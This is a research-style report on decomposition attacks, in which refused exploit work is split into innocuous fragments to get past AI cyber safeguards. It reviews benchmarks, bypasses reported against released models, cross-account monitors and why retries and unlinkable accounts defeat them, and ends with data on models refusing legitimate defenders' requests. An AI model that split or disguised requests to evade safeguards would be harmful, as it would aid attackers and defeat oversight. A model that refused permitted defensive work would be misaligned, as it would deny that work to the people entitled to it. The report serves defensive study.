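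These results show that a model can keep track of a long operation and recover when something goes wrong. They don't show whether it can split the work, because AISI gave the model the whole goal and told it to attack, which a filter would block. The model also started with access to a network that had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Planning an exploit for a hardened program may be harder because, unlike the test network, the program wasn't designed to have a route through it.

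A novice who can't get a plan from a screened model might get one from an unrestricted model, much as the weak model wrote the fragments in some of Jones and colleagues' experiments. Open-weight models could provide the plan because users can remove their safeguards. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the 32-step network until about step 11 and then stalled.

AISI can't tell whether models stall because one step is too difficult or because they can't sustain a long plan. The difference matters for splitting because a stronger model might supply the missing piece if an open-weight model plans well but gets stuck on a hard step. An open-weight model that loses track of the plan can't direct the stronger model any better than a novice could.

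The expertise paradox applies to the planning model too. A model that can split an exploit into good fragments, judge the answers and assemble them could probably almost write the exploit itself. The attacker would gain from splitting only where the stronger model can write pieces that the planner can't write but can recognise as correct. Checking a piece is often easier than writing it, so there is probably some gain, but it should shrink as open-weight models improve.

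### How the premise fares for different attackers

A novice working alone probably can't split and reassemble the work when the exploit is hard. RAND's participants mostly failed at the harder attacks even with AI, and the FortiGate attacker failed at anything that required adapting an exploit. A novice with an unrestricted planning agent might do better, but nobody appears to have published a test of that combination against a well-screened frontier model.

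Novices can still do a lot of harm without splitting up any difficult work. Chris Meserole, who runs the AI developers' Frontier Model Forum, and Sandra Joyce, Google's head of threat intelligence, both testified to Congress in June 2026. In his written testimony, published with Joyce (2026), *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, Meserole cites a 2025 Anthropic report on relatively unsophisticated criminals who profited from AI-assisted hacking, in part by selling ransomware that AI had written. He also expects small water companies, hospitals and local governments to become worth attacking as hacking gets cheaper. But he considers it an open question which attackers will benefit most from advanced AI.

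Later evidence also suggests that the barrier is falling. A threat report described in Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers* (2026) documents real intrusions in which AI ran exploitation largely on its own, issuing thousands of commands across dozens of sessions. The techniques were often familiar, but attackers could use them faster and on more targets.

The premise is plausible for skilled criminals. Joyce testified that criminals had used an AI model to help find a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and turn it into an exploit. They planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google worked with the vendor to patch the flaw first. This was the only confirmed case Google had seen of an attacker using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, though Joyce expected that others were already in use. She doesn't say whether the criminals had to get around any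 safeguards, so the case shows that they could direct a model but doesn't establish whether they could split the work.

One capable person can put this skill into software that others run, like the downloadable tools that copy GTG-1002's methods, so not all members of a gang need the skill themselves. Joyce says attackers have also got useful vulnerability research out of less advanced models by building specialised software around them.

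This may be one reason an attacker's own skill is a poor guide to how dangerous they are with AI. Among the accounts Anthropic banned, Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. However, Claude graded skill from each user's prompts and tool use, and the data doesn't include experts who avoided detection.

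State groups can meet the skill requirement most easily, because they employ people who can plan an exploit and judge the pieces. APT45, a North Korean group that already had this expertise, used AI to work faster. Joyce describes the group sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse exploits and building up a collection that would have been impractical to manage without AI.

Even states have a limited number of experts. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, lists the difficulty of assembling enough of them as one reason cyberattacks have rarely had broad strategic effects. Splitting the work takes up these experts' time. Suppose an expert could supervise ten exploit projects with an unscreened agent but only two when they have to divide the work and check every answer. Screening would then cut that expert's output by 80%, even if it never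 stopped a project.

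## How much refused help split requests recover

Splitting a request takes time, but it may still get an attacker much of the help that the filter was supposed to withhold. On two benchmarks, models that refused a harmful task often answered its fragments. One benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of tasks that misuse workplace software, so neither measures how much of a working exploit an attacker could recover.

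### What to measure

A sound test needs tasks that the safeguarded model refuses when asked openly, because otherwise there is no withheld help to recover. Many safety datasets don't meet this requirement. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that two Claude models answered over 99.9% of the questions in a leading dataset of hazardous knowledge.

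The tasks must also be too hard for the attacker's own model to complete alone. Otherwise, an attack that uses split requests might have succeeded without the model that refused.

Someone then has to check that the assembled result works, since ten correct answers can still fail to work together. For exploits, a program can do most of the checking. Cheng and colleagues explain that an exploit in *ExploitGym* has to break into its target and fetch a freshly generated secret, so code that only looks right doesn't count.

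Finally, researchers have to give the same tasks to the unrestricted model, to find out how much help there was to recover.

These requirements suggest a simple measure, which is the author's own and not an established one. Let S be the success rate with split requests, B the success rate with only the attacker's own tools, and U the success rate with the unrestricted model. Then:

recovered share = (S − B) / (U − B)

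A recovered share of 0% means that splitting requests didn't help the attacker, and 100% means that it helped as much as an unrestricted model would have. Suppose an attacker can complete 10% of the tasks alone, 40% with split requests and 70% with the unrestricted model. Splitting adds 30 percentage points out of the 60 that the unrestricted model would add, so the recovered share is 50%.

Suppose the researchers had measured B with a small, old model, but attackers can download one that completes 35% of the tasks. If S stays at 40%, the recovered share falls to 5/35, or about 14%. The weak baseline made splitting look more than three times as effective as it was. S would probably rise too, because the better model would also do the splitting and assembling. The researchers would therefore have to measure both B and S again.

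Comparing split requests with direct requests to the same model can be even more misleading. A model that refuses every direct request scores zero on them, so the whole 40% would look like a gain from splitting, including the part the attacker could have managed alone.

The measure is unreliable when U and B are close together, because a small error in either then changes the share a great deal. It also doesn't account for speed unless the tasks have a deadline. If the test lasts long enough for an expert to finish without the model, it will show no gain from splitting, however much time the model saves.

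### Multiple-choice questions about biology

Brown and colleagues built their benchmark, *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, to meet the first two requirements. "Stateful" defences take a user's earlier requests into account. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing questions about hazardous subjects to make them more dangerous. They kept a question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, a Claude model refused it, and weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the biology candidates passed, leaving 50 questions. The researchers also made 15 cybersecurity questions.

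In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, split each biology question into fragments, sent them to a stronger model, and used the answers to choose an option. Brown and colleagues also tried a version with extra training in splitting questions, and compared both with four conventional jailbreaks. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Direct request | Split requests | Split requests after extra training | Best conventional jailbreak |
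|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 50.6 | 18.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 41.6 | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 52.8 | 65.6 | 67.3 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 52.0 | 68.8 | 56.7 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 68.4 | 74.0 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 82.0 | 81.2 | 86.1 |

Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the lowest scores on direct requests reflect refusals rather than ignorance. Splitting requests raised scores most for the models that refused most. Splitting was far more effective than the jailbreaks on GPT-5, but a jailbreak did at least slightly better than splitting on four of the seven models.

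Refusals still hindered the attack. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the fragments, which means many must not have passed as harmless. A subject expert might have written better fragments, in which case these results understate how much refused help splitting can recover.

Brown and colleagues measure uplift as S − B, the numerator of the fraction. For GPT-5 that is about 26 points, taking B as 25% because Qwen2.5-7B did little better than guessing. They didn't test an unrestricted GPT-5, so U is unknown. If U were 100%, the recovered share would be about 34%, and a lower U would make the share higher. This rough figure also depends on an answer key made up of answers that the strong models agreed on and nobody tested in a laboratory.

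The researchers also repeated the experiment with stronger open-weight models in place of Qwen2.5-7B, and the gain shrank.

| Attacker's own model | Alone | With split requests to GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | None |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 71% | 37 points |

An attacker with Qwen3-235B gained nothing by using GPT-5, even though the 73% success rate is higher than the 50.6% in the main experiment. Llama's large gain is misleading because its score without help was low partly due to refusals, which an attacker could remove by retraining it.

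The Qwen3 result may also be too reassuring. Agreement among a group of models, including a Qwen3 model, decided which questions to keep, so the benchmark may favour that family. The same attacker's model scored 85%, a gain of 12 points, when it sent its fragments to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less than GPT-5.

### Smaller gains on cybersecurity

The gains on the 15 cybersecurity questions were modest and smaller than in biology. Brown and colleagues say this is partly because the models refused far fewer of the cybersecurity questions to begin with.

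That explains why splitting would add little to a direct request, but not why it added little to what Qwen2.5-7B could do alone, which is the comparison the researchers use to define uplift. If anything, a model that refuses less should answer more of the fragments and so help the weak model more.

Something else must therefore have limited the gain. Perhaps Qwen2.5-7B couldn't combine the answers, which would fit the evidence that reassembly takes skill. Answers about separate tools or techniques may also not help much in choosing which one would work in a particular situation. Or the result may be partly chance, since there are only 15 questions and each is worth almost 7 percentage points.

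Another of the paper's experiments shows that splitting can lose information. On questions the strong model was willing to answer, asking it directly worked better than splitting. Splitting might lose more in exploit development than in a quiz, because each step of exploit development depends closely on the results of the one before.

These small gains are weak evidence that splitting requests would recover little help with exploits. The questions test knowledge about attacks and don't require writing or running code. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, before developers put strict cyber classifiers on their best models. Those classifiers block more requests, which leaves more help for splitting to recover, but they may also block some of the fragments.

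### How well monitors recognised the fragments

Brown and colleagues also tested whether monitors could distinguish fragments of the refused questions from fragments of similar questions that models normally answer. They scored each monitor by its AUC, the probability that it would rate a random harmful item as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | What it read | AUC for split requests |
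|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | One request | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on examples of the attack | One request | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on examples of the attack | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One request | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

Conventional jailbreaks were easier to detect. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on them as released and 0.89 after training. Access to a user's history barely helped this small classifier but helped Llama 3 70B a good deal, presumably because the larger model was better at identifying what several requests had in common.

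Even the history-based defence raised many false alarms. When one in 100 of an attacker's requests was harmful and the defence had to catch 90% of attackers, only 13% of its flags were correct. When requests were judged separately, with the same proportion harmful, the figure was 1.5%. A history-based flag could therefore give an investigator somewhere to start, but a company that banned every flagged user automatically would ban almost seven innocent people for every attacker.

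The results might be better or worse on real traffic. Most chatbot users never ask about dangerous biology, so they would be easier to tell apart from attackers than the comparison group was. For exploit development, the comparison group would be programmers fixing bugs, whose requests may look even more like an attacker's. The history-based defence also assumes the company can link an attacker's requests to one person.

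### Agents that misuse workplace systems

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, ICML 2026) tests agents that work with a simulated company's code repository, database, file storage and messaging system. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks in eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. An automatic splitter built on GPT-4o divides each task into about six fragments, and the agent receives them one at a time with no memory of earlier conversations.

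The scoring comes much closer to meeting the third requirement than a multiple-choice test does. Each task has checkpoints, such as a particular record appearing in the database, and the agent succeeds only if it passes all of them. Fixed rules decide about three-quarters of the checkpoints. GPT-4o helps judge the rest, and its judgments matched a human's in 91% of a sample.

Kothamasu and colleagues tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3.

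| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Fully completed, six agents | At most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

In the refusal figures, a split task counts as refused if the agent declined even one fragment. With about six fragments per task, the agents must have refused only around 1 to 3% of individual requests. Most failures on split tasks came from the agents' mistakes in using the software. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 completed fewer of these tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking.

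This is good evidence that current models often fail to recognise a harmful plan from its parts. How much it shows about uplift depends on the baseline. The researchers used a small Llama model with its safety training removed, which refused nothing and completed no tasks, so the best agent's entire 68.3% counts as uplift.

But attackers can download better models than that. Qwen3-Coder-30B is open-weight and completed 15.7% of the whole tasks as released. GLM-5.3 is also open-weight and is one of the six agents in the table, so it completed at least 42.7% of the split tasks. The closed models add at most 25.6 points over GLM-5.3.

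The share of refused help that splitting recovers can't be calculated because Kothamasu and colleagues didn't run an unrestricted version of a strong model. This omission matters because splitting a task can also make it easier. Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted 76.2% of the whole tasks and completed about a fifth of those. Had it attempted them all with the same success rate, it would have completed about 21%. It completed 32% when the tasks were split. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from having the work laid out in steps rather than from avoiding refusals.

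The splitter also tried to keep harmful details out of the wording of individual requests, so the benchmark tests disguise as well as splitting. Three classifiers that the researchers hadn't used to build the tasks labelled about 97% of these requests harmless when given each one alone. A safeguard that also read the files an agent was working on might detect more.

None of the eight categories is exploit development. The agents mostly did things that an employee with the right access could do, such as changing a record or copying a file. This work is easy to split because each action succeeds or fails separately, whereas most steps in a browser exploit are useless until the whole exploit works.

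### Why Fable 5's zeros don't answer the question

Anthropic's launch figures for Fable 5 cover exploits. According to Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, Mythos 5 scored 88.4% on a test of exploiting Firefox vulnerabilities and 83.8% on CyberGym, while Fable 5 scored 0.0% on both. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the Firefox score is the share of attempts in which the model ran its own code, and the CyberGym score is the share of known flaws it reproduced.

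The two are the same model with different safeguards, so the gap shows that the classifiers recognise an open request for an exploit very well. But in these tests, Anthropic gave the model the whole task, which the classifiers blocked, and did not try to evade the safeguards.

The launch figures give U for the Firefox test but not S or B. Suppose a team could build 2% of the exploits with its own tools and 20% by splitting its requests to Fable 5. The recovered share would be 18/86.4, or about 21%, but Fable 5 would still score zero on whole tasks. That score is compatible with any recovered share, including one close to 100%.

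The tests also used a mode in which blocked requests got no answer. In normal use, blocked requests can go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Fable 5 then performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anyone can use Opus 4.8 directly, so its help belongs in the baseline, and counting it as help recovered from Fable 5 would exaggerate what splitting achieves.

Some testers did try to get past the safeguards. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8, on tasks that Anthropic calls mostly simple. Within hours, AISI found a bypass that worked for single questions about vulnerabilities. It extended the bypass to multi-step work in about two days but didn't complete a long attack. AISI warned that it had too little time to measure how robust the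 safeguards were.

The closest thing to a result on exploit development comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that spent five days repeatedly trying to get Opus 4.8, running with an earlier version of Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a Firefox vulnerability, and succeeded. So a determined team could recover some refused help. But one exploit isn't enough to estimate a success rate, and SC Media doesn't report whether the team split its requests or how much of the exploit the team could have written without the model.

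### The experiment on real exploits

Neither benchmark measures full exploit development on a current model with its deployed safeguards on, and the launch figures don't cover split requests. *ExploitGym* could already supply the tasks and automatic checks for testing split requests against those safeguards.

Both benchmarks used AI models to divide the tasks, which makes the tests easy to repeat but shows little about what a skilled attacker could do. A better test would recruit people of different skill levels to do the splitting, though this would be harder to arrange. One group would get only the best open-weight models, another would also get the safeguarded model, and a third would get the unrestricted one. All three groups would need the same deadline.

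The company's account monitoring would also have to be on. If a team recovered half of the withheld help but lost 20 accounts doing it, the recovered share alone would understate the safeguards' effect.

Outsiders can't run the whole experiment. As *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out, independent evaluators had no access to Mythos 5, so they couldn't measure U. Anthropic, OpenAI or a government institute would have to run the unrestricted group or give vetted researchers access.

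Any result would also go out of date. Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, so some of the help that Fable 5 refused in June is now available. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. If some of those models are open-weight, attackers will be able to do more without the filtered models, and splitting requests will have less refused help to recover, even if the filters stay the same.

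If a developer worries that publishing the experiment would teach attackers which fragments work, it could keep the requests secret and publish only the three success rates, the time each group took, and the number of accounts each group lost.

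## Whether monitoring across requests and accounts can stop splitting

A service that can't spot a harmful fragment could keep a record of the requests it has already answered. Suppose an attack needs four pieces of code. If a user has received three of them, the service blocks the request for the fourth. A programmer who wants only one piece still gets it. The service has to correctly block only one request per attack, and it can wait until the last fragment to do so.

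Monitoring across requests works only if the service groups together the requests that belong to the same attack. This is fairly easy when the attacker uses one account, but may be impossible when they use several.

### Monitors that see the whole history

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* tests monitors on harmful goals split into 3 to 13 requests, which an AI agent carries out in a simulated environment. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of the split tasks, while one that saw the whole conversation caught 95.6%.

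False alarms on one harmless conversation in ten would be too many for a commercial service. The tasks also contain fairly visible harm. In one, the agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords, which a monitor can recognise without any history. But someone splitting up exploit development might show the monitor only crash reports and repairs.

The alarms also often came at the wrong time. Ideally, a monitor raises its first alarm after the agent has taken a harmful step but before the attack is complete. The full-history monitor did this in only 16.6% of harmful conversations, and the best monitor tested did so in 49.5%. Most of the badly timed alarms were early. Some came just one message early, after the user had made a harmful request but before the agent had acted on it, which hardly seems a failure. But others came during preparation that did no direct harm, and a service that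 blocks people at that point will also block people who were never going to do anything wrong.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, built a record much like the one described above. Experts first list the components of each attack. After every session, an AI model marks which components appeared in the answers the user received. The marks stay on the account's record, and the system flags the account once the record contains a large enough share of any attack's components. In 336 test scenarios, the system caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately.

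The published scores imply that about 95% of the flags were correct. If half the scenarios were attacks, the system wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. That error rate would be a serious problem on real traffic, because if one account in 1,000 belonged to an attacker, only about 2% of flags would be correct.

The system can also detect only attacks whose components an expert has listed in advance. Isak and Dressman tested it on phishing and a homemade incendiary device. A good list for exploit development would be harder to write, because a maintainer collects many of the same components as an attacker until the late stages. A filter may recognise those late stages without any record of earlier requests.

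Isak and Dressman assume that the attacker uses one account. If the attacker uses several, the monitor has to identify which requests belong together. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search past requests for ones that serve the same goal as a new request, even if the wording and topic differ. A second model then judges the new request together with the search results. In one version, the second model caught 52% of harmful requests when given one related request and 74% when given five. About 91% of its flags were correct in both cases, though that share would be much lower on real traffic.

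When the bank held 50,000 real user messages about unrelated things, the search's top result served the same goal about 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when Liao and colleagues added similar requests made for other purposes. Harmful goals were harder still, and with further competing goals added, the five search models they compared were right only 51 to 62% of the time.

A monitor for exploit development would have to distinguish attacks from similar requests made for other purposes. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar activity across accounts. The monitor caught 65.8% of simulated attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations, but its advantage over an ordinary monitor shrank as harmless traffic grew.

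### Why a service can't see who combines the answers

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that the requests may not contain the information a monitor needs, so better searching may not be enough.

Three accounts might each ask for a different function. They could belong to three unrelated programmers, or to one attacker who will combine the functions on their own computer. If the service receives the same words from the same accounts at the same times in both cases, even a highly intelligent monitor would have to treat them alike, because it would have the same information. Reading the model's answers wouldn't help, since the same requests lead to the same answers. Letting all three requests through would give an attacker the whole set, but blocking one may mean blocking an innocent programmer.

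Real accounts often reveal more than this, for instance through their timing or how they connect, and Sun and colleagues let the monitor use such clues. The problem arises when the clues don't distinguish the attacker's requests from other people's requests for the same functions.

A monitor that blocks attack requests and matching harmless requests at the same rate offers little protection unless it blocks many of the harmless ones. If it blocks each request with chance q, a task split into n fragments gets through with chance (1 − q)^n. For four fragments and q = 1%, that is 0.99^4, or about 96%. To stop half of these four-fragment attacks, the monitor would also have to block about 16% of the matching harmless requests.

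The attacker does slightly worse with more fragments, because each one gives the monitor another chance to block the attack. At the same 1% block rate per fragment, about 82% of 20-fragment attacks get through. But retries help the attacker far more than extra fragments hurt. If the attacker can repeat each blocked request once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, a four-fragment attack gets through more than 99.9% of the time.

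A monitor could do a little better by concentrating its blocks on one indispensable fragment of each task, the one that the fewest harmless users ask for. Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor can beat this strategy if the attacker gets only one attempt, the attacker's requests are indistinguishable from harmless ones and the aim is to protect every task equally. In their data, stopping every attack this way would require blocking 17.5% of the matching harmless requests. If the monitor could block only 1% of them, it would stop about 6% of attacks.

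### The test on 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues then tested actual monitors on 91 small cyber programming tasks. Commercial models refused each task when asked for it openly, and the attacker's own open-weight model couldn't complete it alone. The protected service answered each fragment separately, and the assembled code passed automatic tests. The experiment therefore meets the main requirements for a fair test of splitting, although the tasks are synthetic and much simpler than a browser exploit.

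The tasks contain 365 operations (separate pieces of functionality), or about four per task. The researchers collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same operations and a large amount of unrelated traffic. They accepted a monitor only if it blocked at most 1% of the matching harmless requests and at most 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

The paper compared ten policies, including one with no defence. In the main test, four of the others blocked none of the matching requests and stopped no attacks. The table shows four that blocked some, when the attacker had one attempt at each fragment. The last column applies (1 − q)^4 to the share of harmless requests blocked and does not come from the paper.

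| What the monitor used | Matching harmless requests blocked | Attacks that succeeded | Expected from blocking at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns in the current request | 1.32% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| A running summary of earlier requests | 0.64% | 97.6% | 97.5% |
| Earlier requests and descriptions of known tasks | 1.38% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| A record of operations already supplied | 1.42% | 93.9% | 94.4% |

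Only the running summary stayed within the limits. All four stopped roughly as many attacks as blocking the same share of requests at random would have, so the extra information about what people were asking for barely helped.

On 11 families of tasks that the researchers did not use to develop the monitors, at least 99% of attacks succeeded under every policy within the limits. The running summary cut attack success to 2.5% on these tasks but blocked 65% of the matching harmless requests.

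The researchers gave the tenth policy information that no real service has: the exact operation each request would supply. With one record for all users, the policy could stop every attack only if it also blocked 22% of the matching harmless requests, because requests from unrelated programmers kept adding up to something that looked like an attack. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no harmless requests but stopped no attacks that came through new accounts.

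Sun and colleagues also worked out that a monitor would stop every attack without blocking any harmless requests if it knew who would combine the answers. Keeping a record of answers can therefore work, but only if the service knows whose record each answer belongs in.

### What the result depends on

The work is a preprint from August 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. It assumes that attackers can get accounts the service can't link, combine the answers elsewhere and try again after a block. If a service can reliably link an attacker's accounts, the limits no longer apply.

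The result also depends on how many harmless users make similar requests. AI models wrote the harmless requests used in the test, and nobody knows how closely they resemble real traffic. When the researchers kept only as many harmless requests as attack requests, the running summary held attack success on the unfamiliar tasks to about 40% on the first attempt, but it rose to 84% by the fifth. Monitoring should therefore work better on requests that few programmers make, such as those for the late stages of exploit development, than on common ones, such as explaining a crash.

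Sun and colleagues describe another favourable case, in which harmless requests for an operation come from accounts the service already knows and the attacker's requests come from new ones. They calculate that by being suspicious of new accounts, the service could stop every attack while refusing about 0.8% of matching harmless requests. But attack success would rise to 37% if the attacker had two attempts at each fragment, and to 92% with sixteen. A real service also gains new customers every day, many of whom want help with ordinary bugs.

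An attacker learns something from each block about what the service won't answer. The provider learns much less, because it usually can't find out whether it stopped an attacker or a programmer doing legitimate work.

Exploit development might leave more clues than these tasks did. Each operation in the test was a separate function, but the steps of an exploit depend closely on one another and concern the same target. An attacker who spread them over several accounts would have to carry details of the target's code from one to the next, which might help a monitor connect the accounts. This would help most with obscure software, because many unrelated people would be asking about the same code if the target were a popular open-source library.

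Sun and colleagues suggest several ways to counter splitting, each of which gives the service more information or limits what an attacker can do with the answers.

Reliably linking accounts to the people who use them addresses the problem most directly. The identity checks in trusted access schemes are one way to do this, but they don't cover attackers who stay on the ordinary model.

A fee or waiting period for each new identity would make retries and extra accounts more expensive or slower. It would probably deter casual misuse more than exploit development, because a good exploit can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars, far more than a few hundred dollars in fees.

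With scoped authorisation, a service would help users only with software or systems they have permission to work on. This suits a company's private code but is much harder to apply to open-source software, which anyone may legitimately study and repair.

The provider could also require people to run the model's code inside the provider's own environment, where it could see which pieces someone combined and what the result did. But programmers usually need to put a repair into their own product, after which the provider can no longer see how they use it.

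### What OpenAI and Anthropic do

OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's safeguards now handle context across conversations better, with more context for its monitors and stricter refusals for users the company considers high risk. OpenAI trained the model itself to be stricter with these users, so the refusals don't depend only on an outside filter.

This should help against someone who keeps using an account after attracting suspicion. It may help less against someone who splits the work carefully, because their requests look like maintenance and OpenAI might never classify the account as high risk. A new account also has no history to judge. OpenAI's launch posts give no detection or false-alarm rates for this part of the system, so its effect on splitting is unknown.

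Anthropic changed its data storage rules so that it could do more monitoring. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' platforms. The rule overrides contracts that promised zero retention, and customers can't opt out if they want to use these models. Anthropic says its purposes include catching new attacks, new jailbreaks and abuse spread over several requests, and reducing false alarms.

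Monitoring across requests depends on such records. Thirty days of records is enough to reconstruct many attacks, but it won't cover the beginning of a project that takes longer. Even a complete log of every account doesn't show who combines the answers, which is the problem Sun and colleagues describe.

Anthropic's alternative for businesses is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which its automated systems scan records in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic announced it with Fable 5.1 and expected to introduce it later in 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. It is unclear whether the systems will be able to compare records held by different customers, which they would need to do to find an attack spread across several businesses' accounts.

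### The cost to privacy

A service can't know in advance which harmless-looking request will turn out to be part of an attack, so it has to store everyone's. Programmers' requests can include unreleased source code and descriptions of unfixed flaws. A thief who got into the logs might learn about vulnerabilities without having to find them.

Forrester reports that Anthropic won't use the data to train new models or for anything other than safety, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes almost all of it after 30 days. These limits matter, but customers largely have to trust Anthropic to follow them. Forrester also notes that the 30-day period matches one in a White House order on sharing new models with the government, and suggests that safety monitoring and government access are becoming closely related. The match is weak evidence of this, because the order concerns access to models,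 and Forrester doesn't show that officials can read customers' conversations.

Isak and Dressman's system needs only a list of the components each account has received, so a provider could in principle delete the conversations and keep the list. That would protect source code better, but an investigator could not check whether a flag was correct, and a customer would have trouble challenging it. The list could also be damaging if it made someone wrongly appear to have been collecting the parts of a weapon.

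Mistakes matter more when a monitor can search a long history. Liao and colleagues warn that their system might combine unrelated past requests into an apparently harmful plan and block an innocent user. They list consent, data retention and access control as problems to solve before deployment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls monitoring a form of surveillance. It also reports that when the agent refused the first harmful step, so that no harm followed, monitors designed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of conversations in most versions of the test.

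The loss of privacy is easiest to justify when the service looks only at one account's recent history on its most capable models. Isak and Dressman's results suggest that this catches many attacks that screening each request separately misses, and the service doesn't have to compare different users' requests. Searching everyone's requests for hidden connections is more intrusive and, if Sun and colleagues are right, can't reliably identify an attacker whose accounts look unrelated. A service could find out which accounts belong to the same person by requiring everyone to prove their identity, but ordinary programmers could then no longer use the model anonymously.

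## What blocking fragments costs programmers and defenders

A service that can't link an attacker's accounts can still try to stop splitting by screening each request more strictly. The last premise of the case against request screening is that this would burden legitimate users too much. The burden depends on how many harmless requests the stricter filter would block and what the people who made them could do instead.

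### Why most flags fall on harmless users

Attackers and maintainers can ask the same question about a crash, so a classifier tuned to catch the attacker's fragment also catches routine debugging. Anthropic's July 2026 classifier against the "fix this code" technique flagged routine debugging too.

Attackers are also rare. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and a classifier flagged 5% of all sessions, a million sessions would contain 100 attacks and produce 50,000 flags. Even if the classifier caught every attack, 49,900 of those flags (99.8%) would be on harmless sessions. With ten times as many attacks, 98% of the flags would still be wrong. For half the flags to be correct, a classifier that caught all 100 attacks could flag only 200 sessions in total.

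A coding agent may send dozens of requests to fix one bug, so a classifier's small error rate per request becomes a much larger one per session. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 5% of 50-request sessions. A programmer who runs ten such sessions a day would be interrupted two or three times a week.

The filter may still be worthwhile. In the example with 100 attacks, the classifier interrupts 499 harmless sessions for each attack it catches. If each interruption takes five minutes, programmers lose about 42 hours per attack caught. That loss is justified if it prevents a break-in at a hospital, but the time is wasted if the attacker tries again from another account or gets the same answer from another model.

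### What a student competition showed

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often models refuse to help defenders. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. They took 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams defend live systems while professionals attack them. Every request came from a defender, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

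The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The rate also varied widely by task.

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

All three models date from 2024, before developers put separate cyber classifiers on their strongest models, so the refusals came from the models' own training. Newer models may be better at recognising defensive work, but the added classifiers may block more of it. The study is good evidence that the problem existed, but a company can't use it to predict how often Fable 5.1 will refuse its security staff.

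The task figures should also be read with some caution, because Campbell and colleagues report percentages without saying how many requests each task had. The 43.8% refusal rate could come from just 7 refusals out of 16 requests.

Requests containing attack vocabulary, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. The paper describes the other requests as equivalent in meaning, but these percentages compare all requests that contained a listed word with all those that didn't. Requests with attack vocabulary may have been refused more often because they asked for riskier things.

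The percentages also imply that only about 5% of the requests contained any of the listed words, so nearly nine in ten refusals must have involved requests without them. Developers therefore couldn't fix the problem by deleting a few words from a list. This fits another result in the paper, where a program that predicted refusals from a request's general meaning scored an AUC of 0.827, while one that used only the presence of attack words or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, little better than chance.

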